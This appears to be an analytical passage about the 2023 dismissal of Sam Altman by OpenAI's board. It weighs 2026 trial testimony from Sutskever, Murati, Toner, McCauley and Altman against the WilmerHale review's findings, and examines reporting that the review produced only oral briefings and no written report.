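The Pachocki allegation is stronger than the others because Sutskever knew what Altman had told him, though he would still have needed Pachocki's account to show the contradiction. The GPT-4 Turbo allegation is weaker than it looks because Sutskever did not know whether the model had gone through OpenAI's deployment safety board, and he conceded that he had not really known whether Altman supported or opposed such a review.

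Some of the memo criticised Altman for indecision rather than dishonesty. Dario Amodei, another future co-founder of Anthropic, had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired, and Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. A director could accept this criticism without concluding that Altman was a liar.

Sutskever had suggested in the memo talking to certain colleagues, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He testified that he did not know whether the other directors had done so and had not discussed it with them. As far as he knew, nobody on the board had spoken to Peter Welinder, whom he had listed as a witness.

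But he did not retract the memo. Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo episode, and he said no.

Sutskever also said that "the process was rushed", which he blamed on the board's inexperience "in board matters". Yet he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". A series of departures in 2023 created that majority. A director who distrusts the chief executive can do little without a majority, so the long wait does not suggest bad faith. But it does mean the haste affected the final steps much more than Sutskever's own decision.

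He still had a stake in OpenAI, which had grown in value since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. Both gave him reason to go easy on Altman, which makes his refusal to disown the memo more credible. They also call for some caution about his criticism of the board's process, which he offered in response to OpenAI's lawyer.

Sutskever confirmed that he had been interviewed for the review, though Eddy asked whether "they" had interviewed him, so it is slightly unclear whether he meant the law firm or the committee. At least three of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman therefore contributed to the inquiry. WilmerHale could have asked Sutskever, as the memo's author, the same questions about his sources. He said he had no reason to doubt Taylor's and Summers's independence, but had been "too removed" to judge the investigation's integrity.

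### Murati and the former directors

Jurors saw recorded testimony from Murati on 6 May 2026. She said her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She also said he had undermined her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

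Her testimony does not contradict her claim in March 2024 that she opposed the firing, because she could have distrusted Altman and still wanted him to stay. But it makes the earlier reports of her complaints hard to dismiss as an invention by former directors. Sutskever's memo included a screenshot of her review of Altman, and that review may have been the private memo that The New York Times described.

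Murati's evidence is also better than Sutskever's on the matters he learned from her, because she was describing her own dealings with Altman. But the two accounts are not independent, so if she misunderstood what Altman told her, Sutskever repeated the mistake.

Toner's video testimony largely followed her 2024 interview, including her account of ChatGPT's launch. She added that she was used to directors not being informed, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). This supports her claim of a long-running problem, but it also means the directors had tolerated it for some time.

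She said the decision to fire Altman began with Sutskever, who had approached her with his concerns. She said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes this testimony and reports that Sutskever appeared on 11 May and confirmed that he had written the memo. He said he had later signed the letter supporting Altman's return because he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed.

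McCauley had been much less visible than Toner since 2023, so her video testimony added more. She said the directors had "buckets of concerns" about Altman's resistance to oversight, his lies, and what senior leaders were telling them. She described "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from his behaviour and a "toxic culture" in which others copied his dishonesty. Piedmont Exedra reported her conclusion that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

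Toner and McCauley relied mostly on other people, including Sutskever and Murati, for information about the culture among Altman's executives. Four witnesses criticised Altman's honesty, but they did not each independently confirm every incident.

### Altman's answers

Altman testified on 12 May. Molo began his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was "completely trustworthy", and Altman replied, "I believe so." When Molo said that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman said he had heard people say that (Bloomberg).

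Molo also asked Altman whether he had misled people in business. Altman said he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Molo objected that this did not answer the question and asked again. Altman said, "I do not think so." In the same cross-examination, according to DW, Molo cited seven former OpenAI officials who had said Altman was not trustworthy.

Altman spoke of "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" when discussing the firing, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, which is close to OpenAI's wording in the summary. His denial that he had tried to deceive the board concerns his intentions. He could have failed to tell the directors about ChatGPT, as Toner said, without trying to deceive them. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what he meant to do, which is harder to establish from documents than whether he sent the board an email.

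Altman testified that when the directors called to fire him, they told him he had not been consistently candid but would not explain why. He said he warned them that announcing his firing in a blog post would cause chaos, and they answered that it was too late to stop (Lopatto and Field, 2026, for The Verge). He also testified that he was unaware of some of the specific accusations against him, according to ABC7 News.

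Altman also explained his role in the OpenAI Startup Fund more fully. He said he had temporarily held the controlling position because he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and anyone else on it would have faced adverse tax consequences. He said he had never received any money from the fund. His account, if true, rebuts the suspicion that he used the fund to enrich himself, but it does not address Toner's complaint that he had not told the board.

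Molo also pressed him about his other investments, including a stake worth around $1.6 billion in the nuclear energy company Helion, of which he owned about a third. Helion is due to supply electricity to OpenAI's data centres. Altman said he recused himself from deals between OpenAI and companies in which he had an interest. Molo's questions did not establish that these investments were a reason for the firing.

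### How the new directors were chosen

The trial produced further evidence about how Taylor came to join the board. Molo presented texts from the weekend after the firing in which Altman, Taylor and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, discussed who should sit on a new board. According to *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*, they were looking for appointments that would please all three, and Taylor was one of the candidates.

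Taylor, who later co-chaired the committee examining Altman's dismissal, had therefore helped plan the new board with Altman. This is a closer connection than earlier evidence had shown, which was only that Altman had proposed Taylor's name to Microsoft. The departing directors still had to accept Taylor. One of them, Sutskever, testified that he had no reason to doubt Taylor's independence. That is some evidence of Taylor's independence, though nobody asked Sutskever whether he knew about these texts.

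Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced, according to Piedmont Exedra. If she was right, the two men receiving WilmerHale's briefings may have been less able to notice any gaps in the lawyers' questions about safety processes.

### How the testimony compares with the findings

The sworn evidence strongly supports WilmerHale's criticisms of the prior Board's process. Sutskever, who voted for the firing, called the process rushed. Altman testified that the directors would not explain their accusation, which matches the finding that they gave him no chance to respond. The finding that they acted without "a full inquiry" now looks too lenient, because the documents they gathered came from an author who wanted Altman gone and had not checked his main claims with the people involved.

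The evidence also supports the finding that the directors did not expect to destabilise OpenAI. Sutskever had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". Altman warned about the blog post only after the directors had decided, so his warning does not show that they foresaw the staff revolt.

Toner and McCauley both testified that they had lost trust in Altman, mainly because of concerns about his honesty. That fits WilmerHale's conclusion that the 17 November statement gave the board's real rationales. They testified more than two years later, in a lawsuit where Altman's honesty mattered to Musk's case, but their testimony matches what they had said since 2024. Sutskever's memo is stronger support because he wrote it before the firing, when nobody yet had to defend the decision.

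The memo also bears on the dispute over safety. The outside directors had received an allegation about a safety review before they voted, so safety was part of their discussions. But Sutskever had listed the allegation under a heading about Altman "lying to Mira", so WilmerHale could reasonably have counted it as a concern about trust.

The testimony also covers events that OpenAI left out of the summary. Sutskever said that on the weekend after the firing, the directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders about merging the two companies and letting Anthropic take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the idea but recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. He did not know which side had made the first approach. The talks were brief and came after the dismissal, so they are weak evidence of why the directors voted for it.

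Sutskever also testified that he had, at least at one point, supported asking Toner to leave the board over her paper, and had discussed this with Altman. Altman's wish to remove her therefore looks less like a private vendetta, but the testimony does not settle whether he misrepresented McCauley's view to other directors.

None of this settles whether Altman's conduct "mandated" removal. David Schizer, a paid nonprofit expert for Musk's side, came closest to addressing this. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. He also called it unacceptable for a chief executive not to give the board complete and reliable information.

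But a board can refuse to accept conduct without dismissing anyone. Schizer was also giving an opinion on assumed facts, and Sutskever, who had brought the allegation to the board, could not confirm some of them. If WilmerHale established those facts, its finding means it considered even this conduct compatible with keeping Altman. If it did not, the finding has little bearing on Schizer's example. The trial did not reveal whether WilmerHale had established them.

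### The verdict

In closing arguments, the lawyers asked the jury to decide whom to believe. A defence lawyer compared Altman with Musk, telling jurors that Altman was a man "whom every other important witness in the case corroborates", according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). But Toner, McCauley, Murati and Sutskever had all testified against Altman about his honesty with colleagues and the board.

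On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late under the statute of limitations, so it did not have to resolve that conflict. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict as the court's own and dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. The court therefore did not decide whether Altman had been honest with the prior Board or whether WilmerHale's review was sound.

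## 2026: whether a written report was ever produced

For two years after the review ended, journalists and former directors described the WilmerHale report as a document that OpenAI had but would not release. In March 2024, OODA Loop wrote that the lawyers had "submitted their report today" and that OpenAI had published only a summary. Bloomberg Law attributed the findings to "a report based on a monthslong investigation", though it may have meant OpenAI's own text. In May 2024, Toner and McCauley complained that OpenAI was withholding the report. As late as February 2026, PYMNTS, relaying a Reuters story, wrote that OpenAI "has not made the report public".

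In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that WilmerHale had never written one. If so, there was no full report for OpenAI to release.

### The wording of March 2024

OpenAI did not mention a written report in its post. It wrote that WilmerHale had "briefed the Special Committee several times", that the committee made its recommendation "after reviewing the WilmerHale findings", and that the committee had released "a summary of findings". This wording is consistent with findings delivered only orally, but most readers would take a summary to be the short version of a longer text, and "reviewing" also suggests that the committee had something to read.

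OpenAI also wrote that the full board had acted "based on the record developed by WilmerHale". Lawyers usually use "record" to mean a body of evidence they can consult later. Here it could mean the documents and interview notes the firm had collected, whether or not anyone turned them into a report.

If The New Yorker is right, OpenAI's post was literally accurate but easy to misread. Fortune stayed closest to the post, writing that the company had published "the summary of WilmerHale's findings".

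### What the reporters found

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz spent a year and a half on the New Yorker article and interviewed more than 100 people. Farrow discussed their findings on a podcast, in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*. He said he and Marantz had "confirmed that this was kept to oral briefings", and that all the public ever got was an 800-word press release. (He was evidently counting the whole of OpenAI's post, about half of which is the summary.)

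Farrow did not explain on the podcast how they had confirmed it. Tech Brew also reported that the investigation produced no written report, but it was describing the New Yorker article, so its report is not independent confirmation.

Two other pieces of evidence also suggest that no report was written. Farrow asked Altman who had received the oral briefing, and by Farrow's account, Altman answered without saying that there was also a report. In his lawsuit, Musk attached five exhibits, none of them a report, when he asked the judge to keep the review from the jury. According to the pretrial order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, they were resolutions "to be adopted", the press release announcing the results, two exhibits of emails about media coverage, and a social media post by Murati. The exhibits are weak evidence, because OpenAI could have withheld a report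 as privileged, leaving Musk with none to attach.

Even without a written report, WilmerHale probably kept written records of its review. Lawyers who conduct dozens of interviews almost always take notes, and the firm needed some way to organise 30,000 documents. Sahni and Levin may also have briefed the committee from an outline or slides. Farrow's remark that the investigation was kept "out of writing" therefore probably applies to the firm's conclusions and the reasoning behind them.

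Farrow said many of the legal experts he consulted found this extraordinary. He contrasted it with WilmerHale's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which led to hundreds of published pages. Those were public companies that had collapsed in accounting scandals, and their shareholders and regulators were demanding an explanation, whereas OpenAI was privately held and solvent. WilmerHale has written long reports for some clients, but that isn't evidence that Taylor and Summers avoided one to hide something.

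### Who heard the briefings

OpenAI wrote only that WilmerHale had briefed the Special Committee. It did not say whether the firm also briefed D'Angelo, or what the three directors elected that day had heard. Those directors were Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart.

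Farrow asked Altman whether the briefing had gone to anyone besides Taylor and Summers. By Farrow's account, Altman replied, "I believe it was given to everyone who joined the board after." Farrow said a person with direct knowledge of the situation had called this a lie. He thought Altman's statement was untrue but added that "perhaps he was misinformed".

The evidence that later directors were not briefed is fairly good, though anonymous. Besides the source who contradicted Altman, Farrow mentioned unnamed board members who were saying "that briefing should have happened", which suggests that it had not. The source may have been one of them. It is also unclear what each side would count as a briefing. If Taylor spent ten minutes telling a new director what the lawyers had concluded, Altman might call that a briefing while the director would not.

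The evidence that Altman lied about it is weaker. He qualified his statement with "I believe", and he would not normally have been in the room while lawyers told other directors about his conduct. He could easily have assumed that new directors got the same briefing as Taylor and Summers.

The later directors' job includes supervising Altman, so they face the same practical problem whether he lied or was mistaken. If WilmerHale had told the committee that Altman probably misreported McCauley's opinion of Toner, but that this was no reason to dismiss him, a director who knew this might check with colleagues before relying on Altman's account of their views. A director who had read only the summary would have no particular reason to check.

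### The case for oral findings

Lawyers involved in the review called it independent and comprehensive, and one director saw no need for a formal report.

Oral delivery is compatible with both claims. Whether an inquiry is comprehensive depends on whom the lawyers interviewed, what they read and how hard they pressed. Lawyers can do all of that well and report the results orally, and a 200-page report wouldn't prove that they had done it well. WilmerHale's lawyers were judging their own work, but they knew better than any outsider how they had done it.

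The director's view makes sense if the only purpose was to help Taylor and Summers reach a decision. They heard from WilmerHale several times over three months and could ask about anything they did not understand, so by March 2024 they would have learned little new from a long document.

Litigation gave OpenAI another reason to avoid a written report, since it already faced Musk's first lawsuit and a reported inquiry by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Privilege would probably have protected a written report as well as a spoken briefing. But OpenAI might have had to defend that privilege in each new case, and one loss or leak could have given its opponents the whole text. They could then have used a careless sentence about Altman's honesty against the company for years.

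A written report is also easy to share. If the committee had circulated one to the full board, it would have had to consider whether showing it to Microsoft's non-voting observer would put privilege at risk.

Saving time may have been another reason not to write a report. Lawyers have to check each statement in a report against the evidence and go through several drafts, which can easily take weeks. Taylor had promised a timely review, and OpenAI's leadership remained unsettled until it was over. A shorter process also meant a shorter wait for employees who had criticised Altman to the lawyers while working under him. Those employees might have preferred that nobody write down what they had said, especially if the witness who complained about the lack of confidentiality was right.

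These are good reasons not to publish a detailed report but weaker reasons not to write one, since OpenAI could have kept a confidential copy for its directors. The company would have taken on some legal risk, but later directors could have read the findings for themselves.

By going without a written report, the committee also gave up a useful test of the lawyers' reasoning. Suppose Murati told WilmerHale that Altman had misrepresented Kwon's view of the GPT-4 Turbo safety review, and Altman denied it. A lawyer giving a briefing could simply say that their accounts differed, but in a report she would normally have to set out both accounts and the messages from the time, then explain whom she believed or why she could not decide. Lawyers sometimes discover while writing such an explanation that they have little support for a conclusion they were comfortable with.

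The lack of a written report may also have hurt Altman. If WilmerHale rejected specific accusations against him, he could have cited those findings in a report, but instead he has to rely on the summary.

### What Michigan's readers could check

WilmerHale published its report on Martin Philbert, the former University of Michigan provost, under its own name, so outsiders could read the findings without relying on the university's description of them. They could see which allegations the lawyers had examined and what university officials had learned about them over the years. The firm also disclosed that Philbert had refused to be interviewed, so readers could allow for the absence of his side.

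The University of Michigan had hired WilmerHale to investigate Philbert, but people with no part in the investigation could use the report for their own purposes. Dartmouth's student newspaper drew on it for a story that Philip Hanlon, Dartmouth's president, had known of misconduct claims against Philbert when Hanlon was Michigan's provost.

Readers cannot check whether WilmerHale, in its OpenAI review, asked Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo or looked for evidence that Altman had told the board he owned the startup fund.

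The Michigan report also has limits. It gave readers WilmerHale's account of its interviews but not the interview notes, so they had to trust the firm to have described the interviews fairly. As a public university, Michigan was under more pressure to publish than OpenAI, which had no comparable obligation to the public, although the board that commissioned OpenAI's review ran a charity.

### Where the findings survive

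Summers resigned from OpenAI's board in November 2025, for reasons unrelated to the review. That left Taylor as the only director from the Special Committee, and his memories of the briefings date from early 2024. Summers, Sahni and Levin also know what the lawyers said, but none of them is on the board or answers to OpenAI's shareholders.

The board has grown. *OpenAI Report Card*, an October 2026 critical assessment of the company's restructuring, counts 11 directors at the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The newest is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. To learn how WilmerHale dealt with Toner's complaint about safety processes, he would have to ask someone who was there, because he would have no report to read.

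Christiano might also be able to see the underlying files. Delaware law gives directors a right to inspect corporate records for purposes related to their role, and a company usually can't invoke its legal privilege against them. OpenAI could argue that a special committee's legal files are an exception. Even if Christiano got access, he would have to reconstruct the lawyers' conclusions from raw interview notes and thousands of documents.

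No interview notes, memoranda or briefing slides from the review are known to have become public by December 2026. Musk's lawsuit made public Sutskever's memo and many private messages, but those existed before WilmerHale began its work or came from other people's files. The draft resolutions among Musk's exhibits are the closest thing to a formal record of the outcome. A board resolution normally records what the directors decided and little or none of the evidence.

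Farrow described a director who apparently wanted to vote against OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. A lawyer at the meeting warned that a vote against it could "trigger too much scrutiny", and the minutes recorded an abstention. OpenAI disputes this account. If it is true, the minutes are incomplete and would mislead readers about the director's position.

A written report would not necessarily have helped in court. Judge Gonzalez Rogers's order restricting testimony about WilmerHale also excluded documents, including a signed agreement and a formal letter, from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had examined OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 and had not objected to it. She objected that nobody from either office would testify, so Musk's lawyers could not cross-examine anyone about the documents. A WilmerHale report would probably have met the same objection unless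 Sahni or Levin testified, and their testimony would have exposed the privileged work behind it.

Farrow suggested that if OpenAI sold shares to the public, shareholders might eventually use Section 220 of Delaware's corporate law to force it to release the records. The section lets shareholders demand certain company records if they have a proper purpose. That would be difficult. Since a 2025 amendment, the law has focused on formal materials such as minutes and papers given to directors, and oral briefings leave few of those. The Special Committee also belonged to the nonprofit's board, while investors would own shares in the for-profit company, so OpenAI could argue that they have no right to inspect the committee's records.

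Farrow also proposed that lawmakers require written records of internal investigations like this one. Such a rule would stop companies from relying on oral briefings alone, but it would make some boards more reluctant to investigate. Even without such a rule, OpenAI could ask WilmerHale to write down what it told Taylor and Summers while the firm still has its notes.
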